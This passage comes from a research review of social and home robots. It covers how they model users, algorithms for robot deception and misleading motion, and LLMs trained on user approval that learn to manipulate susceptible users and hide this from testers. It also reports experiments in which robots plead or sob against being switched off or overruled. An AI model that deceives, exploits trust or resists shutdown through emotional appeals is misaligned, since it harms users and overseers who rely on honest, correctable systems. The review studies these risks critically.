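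GAP contains a similar but simple and harmless model. For each object and destination, it learns how often the user builds on the robot's placement instead of undoing it, and it becomes less likely to repeat placements she tends to reject. It also waits before trying again on the same day. This helps make the robot less annoying, but acceptance is a poor measure of approval. A real user might leave the cereal in the wrong cupboard because moving it is too much trouble, and the estimate would rise just as if she had liked it there.

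Researchers also try to explain compliance through a person's attitude to the robot. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) cites a model by Ghazali and colleagues that uses trust and liking to predict whether people will comply with a persuasive robot or react against it. A robot using this model would first have to estimate the person's trust and liking from signals that are about as ambiguous as those for emotion. Counting what the person does avoids that step, so it is probably more reliable for a robot that sees them every day. Only experiments can show whether acting on the estimate would sway the person more than the same plea made to everyone.

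### What language models and memory have added

With the methods above, somebody has to decide in advance what to count. Language models relax this requirement because a robot that has one can store a remark such as "my sister and I aren't speaking" as text, even if no engineer provided a field for family quarrels. Researchers were already using language models before 2024 to help robots carry out instructions. Two later systems that Gonzalez and colleagues discuss, LaMI (2024) and AssistantX (2025), use them to let robots interact through several channels and offer help without being asked.

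Vonschallen and colleagues distinguish embedded knowledge, the patterns a model acquired in training, from situated knowledge, which it receives for the occasion, for example in a prompt. A robot can learn about its user from existing records or from the conversation itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches stored text for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The robot can then bring up a user's sister months after the user mentioned her, even if the model itself has not changed.

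GAP uses a language model to sort its observations. The model reads each day's log and writes a name, such as "cereal_or_oatmeal_breakfast", and a description for each of the user's goals. It merges or revises them over time. Other parts of the program then learn when and how the user pursues each goal.

On their own, language models are bad at predicting a person's routine. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave one the current activity and a list of candidates but no history of the user, it scored zero at predicting objects. Patel and Chernova gave another up to 14 days of the user's history, but with the simulated user who reacted to the robot, it created much more work than it saved. A robot can't learn where a particular person keeps her bowls from general knowledge about how people live, and even a record of her days is not enough without a good method for using it.

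Longer memory also creates problems. An old record may be out of date, for example if the user has since made up with her sister. Andriella and colleagues report that researchers on robot memory now treat forgetting as a useful function. Andriella's team also points out that a robot can combine harmless details into conclusions about health, mood or relationships that the user never disclosed. Data protection law may restrict such profiles, but collecting the details one by one would not look intrusive to the user.

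These routine-learning systems are research prototypes. GAP has worked only in simulation, and GLOBE's physical trial was a proof of concept. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) comes closer to daily life by using video of a real person, but only one, filmed on five days. Each day the person followed the same sequence of eating cereal, working at a laptop and leaving the desk. The researchers labelled the video frames by hand with the most natural way to help, such as bringing the milk, or with no action.

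Products are harder to assess, because manufacturers do not have to publish what their robots infer about their owners. A product can matter a great deal to its user without doing chores or holding a conversation. Andriella and colleagues mention a resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal that care homes use with people who have dementia. Firms are also developing humanoid robots for housework, where learning a household's routines would be much more useful. Neither kind of robot necessarily has the abilities of the prototypes, and a robot that remembers a name and a few facts may not have a working model of its owner's weaknesses.

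Woodrow Hartzog, a scholar at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, predicts in the center's *These are the ways robots deceive us* that robots in people's homes will have "much more detailed pictures" of what appeals to those people than websites do, along with biases to exploit. The prototypes make this fairly believable for habits but much less so for feelings. Axelsson and Seeck make a related argument in a May 2026 article on surveillance and manipulation by social robots. According to Andriella and colleagues, the article analyses the dangers through surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it, and governmentality, a social theory term for governing people by shaping how they conduct themselves. This theoretical work explains why a company might want a detailed model of its customers, but it doesn't measure how good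 such models are.

### What a physical body adds

A phone, like a robot, can run a language model and store a user's habits, but a robot's body gives it more ways to gather data. It can follow its owner into another room, approach her and start a conversation to get an answer. The robot's body may also change how she responds, though the evidence that Andriella and colleagues collect on this is mixed.

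In healthcare settings, people reported more trust in a physical robot than in a tablet, and followed its instructions more. A review of 65 studies by Deng and colleagues found that people perceived physical agents more favourably than virtual ones, and that a body could also improve performance on a task. However, Van Maris and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart. Kontogiorgos and colleagues found none between a robot and a smart speaker, although people were more willing to keep using the robot after it had failed. In one study of children playing games, the only notable advantage of a physical robot was that the children enjoyed it more when it gestured.

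Van Maris and colleagues found that people trusted the robot more in later sessions. Andriella and colleagues take this as a hint that a body might help a robot persuade, but people may simply have got used to the robot. They then conclude that physical embodiment "actively amplifies" the effects of artificial agents, which is a stronger claim than these results support. A body seems to help in some settings and on some measures, but it does not consistently increase trust.

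There is less evidence on whether a robot's body makes personalisation more effective. Leyzberg and colleagues found that people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from personalised tutoring by a voice or an on-screen character. All three tutors were personalised, so the comparison shows only that the body helped. Testing whether the body also increases the effect of personalisation would require comparing personalised and unpersonalised tutoring, each with and without a robot.

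## How a robot can work out when and how to deceive

A robot with a model of a person can predict how she will respond. To deceive her, the robot must also decide whether a false impression would benefit it and which signal would produce that impression. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) published an early algorithm that makes both decisions. They borrow a broad definition from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, whether or not anyone intends it. In their running example, soldiers overrun a military base, and a valuable robot has to hide from them and leave misleading traces.

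### When a false signal would pay

The algorithm represents an encounter as an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses for every combination of their actions. From this table it calculates *interdependence*, which is how much each party's result depends on what the other does, and *correspondence*, which is how far their interests agree. Correspondence runs from −1, when one party's gain is the other's loss, to +1, when they gain together. The robot treats deception as worthwhile only if interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33, thresholds set by Wagner and Arkin.

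Both conditions follow from the definition. If the other party's choice makes no difference to the robot, the robot gains nothing by changing it. If their interests agree, a true signal serves the robot just as well. Wagner and Arkin checked the test against some standard situations from game theory:

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deception worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both do best by working together | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
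| Competition: each gains what the other loses | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma: each does best by defecting while the other cooperates | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Trust: both do best by cooperating, but not if the other may defect | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |

The subscription robot would probably pass this test on the evening its owner puts on her coat, because its hours of use depend on her decision and she would be better off going out. A robot whose objective was her health would usually fail it when reminding her to take her tablets, because they both benefit if she takes them. The test measures only advantage, not whether a lie would be permissible.

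In a simulation with 1,000 matrices filled with random payoffs, 19.1% met the conditions. A simulated robot that deceived its partner in those cases earned significantly more than one that never did, even when the deception failed one time in five. But the simulation assumed that the robot could replace the partner's beliefs about the situation with false ones. It is also weak evidence of how often a robot would meet such situations in a home, where the payoffs are not random.

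### Choosing the signal

Suppose that a robot can hide in a left or a right corridor and that a seeker has time to search only one. Wagner and Arkin give success a value of 10 and failure a value of −10, which produces this matrix:

| | Robot hides on the left | Robot hides on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches left | Seeker +10, robot −10 | Seeker −10, robot +10 |
| Seeker searches right | Seeker −10, robot +10 | Seeker +10, robot −10 |

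The robot hides on the left, so only the first column is real, but the seeker doesn't know this. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the seeker's action that would be worst for the robot, which is searching left.
2. It works out the false picture that the seeker should have. It subtracts 20 from the seeker's payoff for searching left, which falls from +10 to −10, and adds 20 to the payoff for searching right, which rises from −10 to +10.
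3. For each false signal available, it predicts how the seeker's expectations would change, and it selects the signal that brings them closest to the false picture.
4. The robot gives the signal before the seeker chooses, and then hides.

The third step depends on the robot's model of its partner. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a seeker with a camera sees tracks leading right and becomes 90% sure that the robot is there. Searching right is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the seeker, and searching left is worth −8, which is close to the false picture. If the seeker has no microphone, a noise from the right would leave both corridors worth 0, so the robot should leave tracks. If the seeker has a microphone but no camera, the robot should make the noise instead. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so which lie will work depends only on the seeker's sensors.

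Wagner and Arkin simulated a robot hiding from a seeker, with three corridors and three kinds of false signal: tracks, sounds and heat. Each seeker had a random combination of camera, microphone and infrared sensor, or none at all. Before hiding, the robot could ask the seeker up to three questions about these sensors, which the seeker answered honestly. The robot escaped in 78% of games when it asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions.

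A seeker that chose a corridor at random would miss the robot about 67% of the time. Deceiving without any knowledge of the individual seeker therefore raised the robot's escape rate by about 11 percentage points, and full knowledge of the seeker's sensors raised it by another 17. The second gain is about as large as it could be. If all eight combinations of sensors are equally common, one seeker in eight has no sensors and has to guess, so even a robot that fooled all the others would escape in about 96% of games.

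The knowledge in this experiment was very simple, and the robot got it by asking. The robot also knew in advance how each signal would affect a seeker that could detect it. With a person, a robot can usually tell which signals she is able to detect, but it is often unsure how she will interpret them.

### Hide-and-seek with real robots

In the physical experiment, two small wheeled robots played the game in a laboratory. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and the hider tended to knock some of them over as it passed. Each robot first made its own ten drives to each place and recorded which markers fell. To deceive the seeker, the hider drove towards one place until it had knocked over the corresponding markers, then turned and hid somewhere else.

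The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. A seeker guessing at random would miss at least that often about 30% of the time, so the total alone is weak evidence that the markers misled the seeker. The individual trials are more convincing, and they suggest that the failures came from the hider's driving rather than its choice of signal. In the 13 trials in which the markers fell as planned, the seeker went to the wrong place every time. All 5 failures were among the other 7 trials, in which the hider left the wrong pattern because it missed a marker or hit one by accident.

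No person took part in either experiment. Each game was a single encounter, and neither side learned from earlier games, whereas people remember being fooled. Wagner and Arkin left out learning so that the experiment would not become a contest between learning programs.

### Paths that suggest the wrong destination

A robot can also mislead people through its movement alone. In *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied how people conceal where they are heading and then built a mathematical model that lets a robot do the same.

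Models of this kind rely on the idea behind the preference formula in the last section, but with the roles reversed. The person now watches the robot and assumes that it tends to take short routes. She therefore considers a destination less likely the bigger the detour it would imply. One common way to write this is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ e^(−β · detour(G))

Here G is a possible destination. The detour is the distance the robot has already covered, plus the shortest remaining distance to G, minus the length of the direct route from the start to G. The number β measures how strongly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently.

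Suppose two tables stand 2 m ahead of a robot, one 1 m to the left and the other 1 m to the right. The robot is going to the right-hand table but first walks halfway to the left-hand one. At that point, it has taken the most direct path towards the left-hand table, whereas going to the right-hand table this way involves a detour of 0.68 m. With β = 5, the observer gives the left-hand table a probability of 97%, and with β = 1 only 66%. Creating this false impression makes the robot's route about 31% longer. If it walked straight up the middle instead, the observer would have no reason to favour either table.

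Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call the middle route *obfuscation* because it leaves several goals plausible, and reserve "deception" for making a false goal look the most likely. They add that a robot must eventually reach its real goal, so if people can see everything it does, the deception ends before it gets there. In the example, it ends when the robot crosses the midline between the tables.

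The book by Sreedharan and colleagues is mainly about robots that make themselves understood. A robot that models what people expect of it can make its goal obvious early, or explain itself when it does something surprising. To make a robot hide its goal instead, they use the same underlying search algorithm but change the conditions that a finished plan must meet. Similarly, the shell-game robot's designers changed how it scored outcomes but not how it predicted them.

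### Fooling people repeatedly

Dragan and colleagues used a robotic arm to test three deceptive paths on people: an exaggerated move towards the wrong target, a path that switched between the two targets, and an ambiguous path between them. Each path deceived people once but stopped working when the arm repeated it. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021) summarise these results in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications* and try to fix this weakness.

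Ayub and colleagues therefore made a simulated robot vary its behaviour. It could use any of the three paths, with or without a last-minute turn to the other target. It could also go straight to its real target, since someone who has seen several tricks may no longer trust an honest move. After each round, their adaptive algorithm made the type of path just used less likely in the next round and the less-used types more likely.

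Sixty people aged 18 to 25 each watched 20 rounds on a screen. They used a slider to show which target they expected, and could adjust it as the robot moved. Half watched a robot that used the adaptive algorithm, and half watched one that chose its paths at random. The error score was the slider's average distance from the true target, from 0 (right throughout) to 1 (wrong throughout).

With the adaptive algorithm, the average error stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 for all 20 rounds. With random selection, the error was similar for the first four rounds and then significantly lower. People were evidently learning to read the randomly varied robot but not the adaptive one. However, someone who left the slider in the middle would also score 0.5, and the adaptive robot's result was significantly above that only in the first round. For most of the experiment, the adaptive robot left people unsure,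 which is closer to obfuscation than to making them believe something false.

The participants also knew that they were playing a guessing game and had nothing to lose. They rated the robot as very entertaining (6.1 out of 7) and not very trustworthy (2.2). The algorithm recorded the paths it had shown but not each person's guesses, so it would have treated someone who always fell for the exaggerated path the same way as someone who never did.

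### Exploiting the assumption that a robot is straightforward

The designers of all these systems set out to build a robot that conceals or misleads. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) show how a robot can mislead someone even though its objective contains no term for deceiving her. The robot knows both its own objective and the person's, but the person has to infer the robot's objective from its behaviour. Losey and Sadigh call her *trusting* if she assumes that the robot acts as though she already knew its objective, and so doesn't consider that it might choose an action to influence what she infers.

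The main example is about setting a table. A person and a robot both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. There are two turns, and on each turn one of them can bring up to two plates. Each plate on the table at the end is worth 1 point to each of them. Carrying u plates in one turn takes 0.2u² points off the robot's score or 0.25u² points off the person's.

If the person knew the robot's cost factor, the robot would bring two plates on each turn. It would score 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4, and she would score 4 without doing anything. If the robot models her as trusting, it brings only one plate on the first turn. A straightforward robot would do this only if a second plate weren't worth the effort. The second plate would add three times the cost factor to the robot's cost, so she concludes that the factor is at least 1/3, when it is really 0.2. Believing that the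 robot finds plates hard to carry, she brings two herself on the second turn.

| | Robot carries everything | Robot misleads a trusting person |
|---|---|---|
| Plates brought by the robot | 2, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| Plates brought by the person | 0, then 0 | 0, then 2 |
| Robot's score | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Person's score | 4 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot never makes a false statement, but its single plate creates a false impression because the person takes it as evidence of what the robot can comfortably do.

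Losey and Sadigh also calculated that a robot can deceive a fully rational person who knows that it takes her beliefs into account. If she initially considers a wide range of costs equally likely, she still ends up carrying two plates. If she has good reason to think that the robot's costs are low, one plate doesn't convince her, and the robot has to carry all four. A trusting person with the same information is deceived.

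Misleading behaviour can also benefit the person. In a simulation in which a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, the robot first pulled it the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that the robot gave little weight to reaching the goal and took over, and both did better overall than when the robot simply pushed. The person had at first greatly underestimated how much weight the robot gave to saving effort, and the pull also moved that estimate in the right direction. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table away wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than if it had been straightforward.

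Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum. The robot always helped in one condition and began by unbalancing the pendulum in the other. The volunteers worked significantly more in the second condition, although the pendulum spent less time upright. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but were much less likely to think the second one wanted the pendulum upright.

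This experiment shows that such behaviour can change what people do and infer, but the robot didn't discover the trick itself, because the researchers set the unbalancing move by hand as a simple rule inspired by their model. The volunteers' conclusion was also partly correct. One survey item asked whether the robot had a different objective from theirs, and its stated objective included keeping them involved as well as keeping the pendulum upright.

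### Reverse psychology

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports a similar effect in a simulated team of a robot and a person with a shared goal. The team searches 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first, then advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear unnecessarily wastes time, but entering a dangerous site without it leads to injury. The robot plans its advice to minimise both losses over the whole mission.

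The robot tracks a person's trust by keeping one total for good experiences and another for bad ones. Correct advice adds 10 to the good total and wrong advice adds 20 to the bad total, because people tend to react more strongly to failures. Trust is the good total divided by the sum of both, and it is also the probability that the person follows the advice. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what she does when she doesn't follow the advice. In the *disuse* model she relies on her own judgement, and in the *reverse-psychology* model she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

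Suppose the good total is 50 and the bad total is 100, so trust is one third, and the robot has detected a threat. Under the reverse-psychology model, if the robot honestly advises the person to put on her gear, she will do so with a probability of only 0.33. If it tells her she doesn't need the gear, she will put it on with a probability of 0.67. Because there was a threat, that advice turns out to be wrong, so the bad total rises to 120 and trust falls to 0.29. The next piece of false advice will work with a probability of 0.71. A robot that plans ahead therefore gives bad advice on purpose and lowers trust further, because it can steer a person who reliably does the opposite as easily as one who reliably obeys.

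Under the disuse model, the robot did not give false advice because it gained nothing by doing so. A person who distrusted the robot would ignore it. The mission and the robot's objective were the same in both cases, so the manipulation came from combining that objective with a particular assumption about the person.

To prevent this manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for every action that increased trust. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. For comparison, the penalty for entering a dangerous site was 49 points larger without gear than with it. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations as long as several sites remained, even if trust began slightly below one half. At the last site it still manipulated a distrustful person, because there were no later missions in which trust would matter.

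The correction barely lowered the mission score when trust started high. When trust started at one third and the person did use reverse psychology, the correction lowered the average score from −768 to −833 for a robot that had modelled her correctly. But manipulation lowered the score if the robot had misjudged her. When she relied on her own judgement, a robot that wrongly assumed reverse psychology scored −809, compared with −711 for one with the right model.

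Guo and colleagues simulated each mission 10,000 times but tested none of this on people. They cite research in which people use reverse psychology on each other, but that does not establish that anyone consistently does the opposite of what a robot says. Their bonus for trust worked because the simulated robot could earn trust only by giving advice that turned out to be correct, so rewarding trust amounted to rewarding accuracy. A companion robot might also win its owner's trust through flattery, which the same bonus would then encourage.

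### Deception by design and deception through optimisation

| Work | What the designers specified | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Arkin | False signals and a test for when to use them | No, only in simulation and on robots |
| Dragan and colleagues | Movement that conceals the robot's goal | Yes |
| Ayub and colleagues | A set of paths and a rule for varying them | Yes, with an on-screen robot |
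| Losey and Sadigh | A task, the cost of effort and a trusting person | Partly, with a misleading move set by hand |
| Guo and colleagues | A mission and a person who may do the opposite | No, only in simulation |

In the first three works, someone asked for deception or concealment, and an engineer could find the part of the program that provides it. In the last two, the robots optimise a task, and misleading the person turns out to be a good way to do it. The plate-carrying robot's objective includes only plates and effort, so an engineer who searched it for deception would find none. Deleting a list of false signals wouldn't prevent the deception either, because the robot misleads with an ordinary action, bringing one plate.

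The aggressive shell-game robot falls between the two groups. Its programmers made its partner's loss the objective but did not specify when it should point to the wrong button. The objective of Losey and Sadigh's robot does not include the person's loss, so the robot would mislead her in the same way even if doing so benefited her.

Even so, the designers of these last two robots specified that the person was trusting or contrary, and the planning algorithm computed how to exploit that weakness. A more worrying possibility is that software could find a weakness that nobody had described to it. The clearest experiment on this used language models rather than robots.

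Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was approval from simulated users, in settings that included conversations about personal problems and help with bookings. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

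An invented example shows why it matters whether a model can tell users apart. Suppose that manipulation raises approval by one point with a susceptible user and lowers it by one point with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everyone changes average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible users changes the average by +0.02. The gain is small, but nothing offsets it, so training will tend to reinforce the behaviour if the model can recognise those users, and testers who don't resemble them wouldn't see it.

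The team also tried to prevent the problem by adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real users would reward manipulation.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also flattered users in general rather than targeting susceptible people.

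In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. As in the earlier experiment, deception was a by-product of rewards for winning over an audience.

The 2026 robotics research discussed above has not tested whether a robot would learn to do the same. Patel and Chernova's system learns only where to put things from its user's reactions, and the warning by Andriella and colleagues about optimising for engagement rests on argument rather than experiment. To test this possibility, researchers would have to train a robot on its users' approval or continued use, then compare how it treats users who give in easily with how it treats the others.

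## Experiments in which robots appeal to emotion

The subscription robot's claim that it would miss its owner works only if she responds to a machine's apparent feelings. Researchers have tested whether people do, most directly by having a robot beg them not to switch it off. They wrote the robot's pleas themselves, so the results show only how people respond to such pleas.

### Robots that beg to stay on

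*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on how alive a robot seems to people. The researchers reasoned that nobody should mind switching off a mere machine, so hesitation might measure how alive the robot seemed. Their robot, iCat, is 38 cm tall and can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Each participant spent eight minutes with it trying to solve Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and it either asked politely whether it could make one or insisted it was its turn.

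Participants had learned from the instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to plead. It spoke more and more slowly as the participant turned the dial that switched it off.

Everyone switched the robot off. Bartneck and colleagues analysed 38 of their 49 participants, having excluded the rest mainly because a software fault had made the game too easy. On average, these people took the following times to finish switching it off:

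| | Polite robot | Insistent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 seconds (8 people) | 15.3 seconds (8 people) |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 seconds (11 people) | 11.8 seconds (11 people) |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of the delay came before people touched it. Some of them spent that time arguing. Bartneck recalled in a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, republished by KAZU (2013), that participants apologised to the robot and explained that they really had to do it.

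The experiment suggests that the same plea delays people longer when it comes from a robot that has been helpful and polite. This is uncertain, because the slowest group had only eight people and their times varied widely. Timing also started when the experimenter gave the order, so anyone who let the robot finish speaking counted as hesitating. The experiment can't show how much difference the plea itself made, because the robot pleaded with every participant.

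*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared a chatty robot with a purely functional one. The 85 participants, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants, the robot joked, talked about its birthday and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it simply confirmed each answer.

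The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and that participants could switch off the robot if they liked. In 43 cases the robot cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again. In the other 42 it stayed silent.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who didn't (2%). With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between about 13 and 42 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Among those who did reach for the switch, the average delay was:

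| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a chatty conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| After a functional conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The objection roughly doubled the delay overall, from 4.7 to 10.0 seconds, and more than tripled it after a functional conversation. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to have the greater effect. They suggest that people needed time to make sense of the businesslike robot's outburst of fear because it contradicted their impression of the robot. The times in that group also varied greatly, so a few very slow people may have raised the average. The style of conversation did not significantly affect whether people left the robot on.

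The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, some giving more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid. Six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wanted to see whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

The experiment compared a frightened objection with silence, but not with an unemotional objection such as "please leave me on". The six people who mentioned the robot's will might have complied with an unemotional objection too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot's objection can change what people do, but weaker evidence that the display of fear caused the change.

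A difference in instructions may explain why nobody in the earlier experiment gave in. Bartneck's participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann's were only told that they could. Another experiment by Bartneck and others, described by Horstmann and colleagues, also suggests that instructions matter. It repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot in place of the human who seemed to receive electric shocks. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them followed the experimenter's instructions up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human victim.

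A robot's distress may therefore have little effect on people following orders. The subscription robot's owner is more like Horstmann's participants, because nobody has told her to go out or to cancel.

### Crying and protest when compliance has a cost

Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in which participants could either perform a boring task or give a robot a hard shake. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. In a related experiment, people were more likely to feel guilty about shaking the robot if it cried or widened its eyes to look sad.

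In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) tested whether a robot's distress could make people abandon an instruction. Participants had to order a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, one of which it had just built and shown off. The robot obeyed some participants, but with others it objected that it had worked hard on its tower and, if they insisted, began to sob. Everyone with the obedient robot had the tower knocked down, while about half of those who saw the protest let it stand. This result is stronger than Bartneck's because these participants also had a task to complete.

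The researchers wanted to know whether a robot could protect others by talking its operator out of an unethical order. The same sobbing would presumably also work for a robot trying to protect its manufacturer's subscription revenue.

Two follow-up studies examined which features of the robot mattered. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot protest, and their initial results showed no significant difference in what people did. People might still have been responding to the sound of a voice rather than to the robot's objection and its reasons. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested this in *When Robots Object* and report evidence that a protest in words can be useful without being spoken aloud.

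### Emotional appeals compared with other kinds of persuasion

None of these studies compares an appeal to emotion with a good argument. The jelly-bean experiments, in which a robot said that using its guess would make it happy, come closer. In the first, *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2019), two robots competed to influence 200 people's estimates of how many beans were in a jar. The experiment compared ten persuasive strategies, including an insult. According to University of Toronto Engineering, one robot told people they would be idiots not to take its guess.

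Saunderson had expected the logical strategy to work best, but the emotional strategy did slightly better. In the logical strategy, the robot pointed repeatedly at the jar, as if counting, and said what its computer vision system had detected. Because the ten strategies were spread over 200 people, the comparison between any two was imprecise. Saunderson and Nejat called the study exploratory and concluded only that the emotional and logical strategies had the most potential.

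Saunderson and Nejat (2022) followed up with a simpler design in *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*. One robot used either the emotional or the logical strategy while the other behaved neutrally. This time the emotional strategy was significantly more persuasive than either the logical strategy or neutral behaviour. Age and gender made no significant difference. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robot's suggestion than people in the life sciences and humanities, so technical training does not appear to have protected them from being persuaded.

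The participants had little reason to care about the number of beans, so the result doesn't establish that people prefer a robot's feelings to its evidence. Someone who is unsure of her own estimate and loses nothing by being wrong can easily be nice to a robot by accepting its suggestion. Participants may also have doubted that the robot could count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The guessing game doesn't show whether people would respond the same way when making a medical decision or a large purchase.

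Babel and colleagues, who include Saunderson, now classify the emotional line as a serious form of deception. They rank machines from 0 to 3 by how human the machines claim to be. A level 1 robot may look human but keeps reminding people that it is a machine. A level 2 robot talks as though it had aims of its own, and a level 3 robot claims emotions or a lasting self. The line about being happy approaches level 3, which the researchers would permit only in rare cases and with the user's prior consent. One of their examples is a machine that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die", which is nearly what the subscription robot says to prevent a cancellation.

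### Cuteness

A robot's appearance can also influence people before it says anything. Lacey and Caudwell argue in *Cuteness as a 'Dark Pattern' in Home Robots* (2019) that an endearing appearance can work against the owner. Designers use the term *dark pattern* for an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as one with a cancellation button that is hard to find. A cute robot looks small, harmless and in need of care, so its owner feels in charge even though it may be recording her home and sending the data to a company. She enjoys the robot immediately and can easily overlook the later loss of privacy.

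This is an argument about design, and it has little experimental support. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) cites Boxie, an MIT robot that obtained a lot of personal information from people because it was "adorable and unthreatening". It is hard to know how much Boxie's looks contributed without an equally talkative but ugly robot for comparison. The paper also mentions a robot that got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own, a result that reciprocity seems to explain better than cuteness does.

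They worry more that telling people about such techniques may not protect them. They compare this to the way film viewers become attached to characters they know are invented. This is close to Sætra's idea of partial deception and would explain why adults who presumably knew a robot was a machine still apologised to it.

### Attachment among older adults

All the experiments so far involved brief encounters, mostly with young adults. A companion robot would have months to build a relationship, often with an older person. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), van Maris, Zook and colleagues followed residents of two English retirement villages through eight sessions over four weeks. The team included Winfield, who had worked on the shell-game robots. Seventeen people took part, and the analysis covers 14, aged 61 to 90.

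In each session, a Pepper robot spent five to eight minutes teaching a participant about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Its style was either neutral or emotive. In the emotive style, it raised its voice and chin and spoke faster for happy topics, and did the opposite for sad ones. Ten people had four sessions with each style, in varying order, and a control group of four had only neutral sessions.

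Van Maris and colleagues call the emotive style "emotional deception" because the robot displayed feelings it did not have. They could not observe directly whether anyone was deceived, so they looked for indirect signs in questionnaires about qualities such as the robot's intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness. The ten participants' answers did not differ significantly between the emotive and the neutral robot.

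These ten people saw the robot as more of a social being than the control group did. But the researchers compared the groups on 13 such scales, and if the scales were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant difference by luck. The ten also agreed more with "I have feelings for Pepper", one of nine statements about attachment. Both results are weak evidence because the control group had only four people.

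Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not change significantly over the four weeks, although the researchers had expected it to grow. Two people, however, scored high after the fourth session and stayed high, even at the debriefing, when the robot was no longer there. Average trust in the robot rose with attachment, from 2.75 out of 5 in the low group to 3.75 in the high group. But the published statistics imply 24 sets of answers from 14 people, so the analysis apparently counted some people twice, making the evidence for this link look stronger than it is.

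After the sessions, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people thought so, and all three found it acceptable because a robot without emotions would have been less pleasant. Two of the three were the highly attached participants. The others mostly said that they had never taken it for anything but a machine. Four people said they would miss Pepper, although two of them had scored low on attachment. (The paper's discussion puts the share at 36%, which would be five people.)

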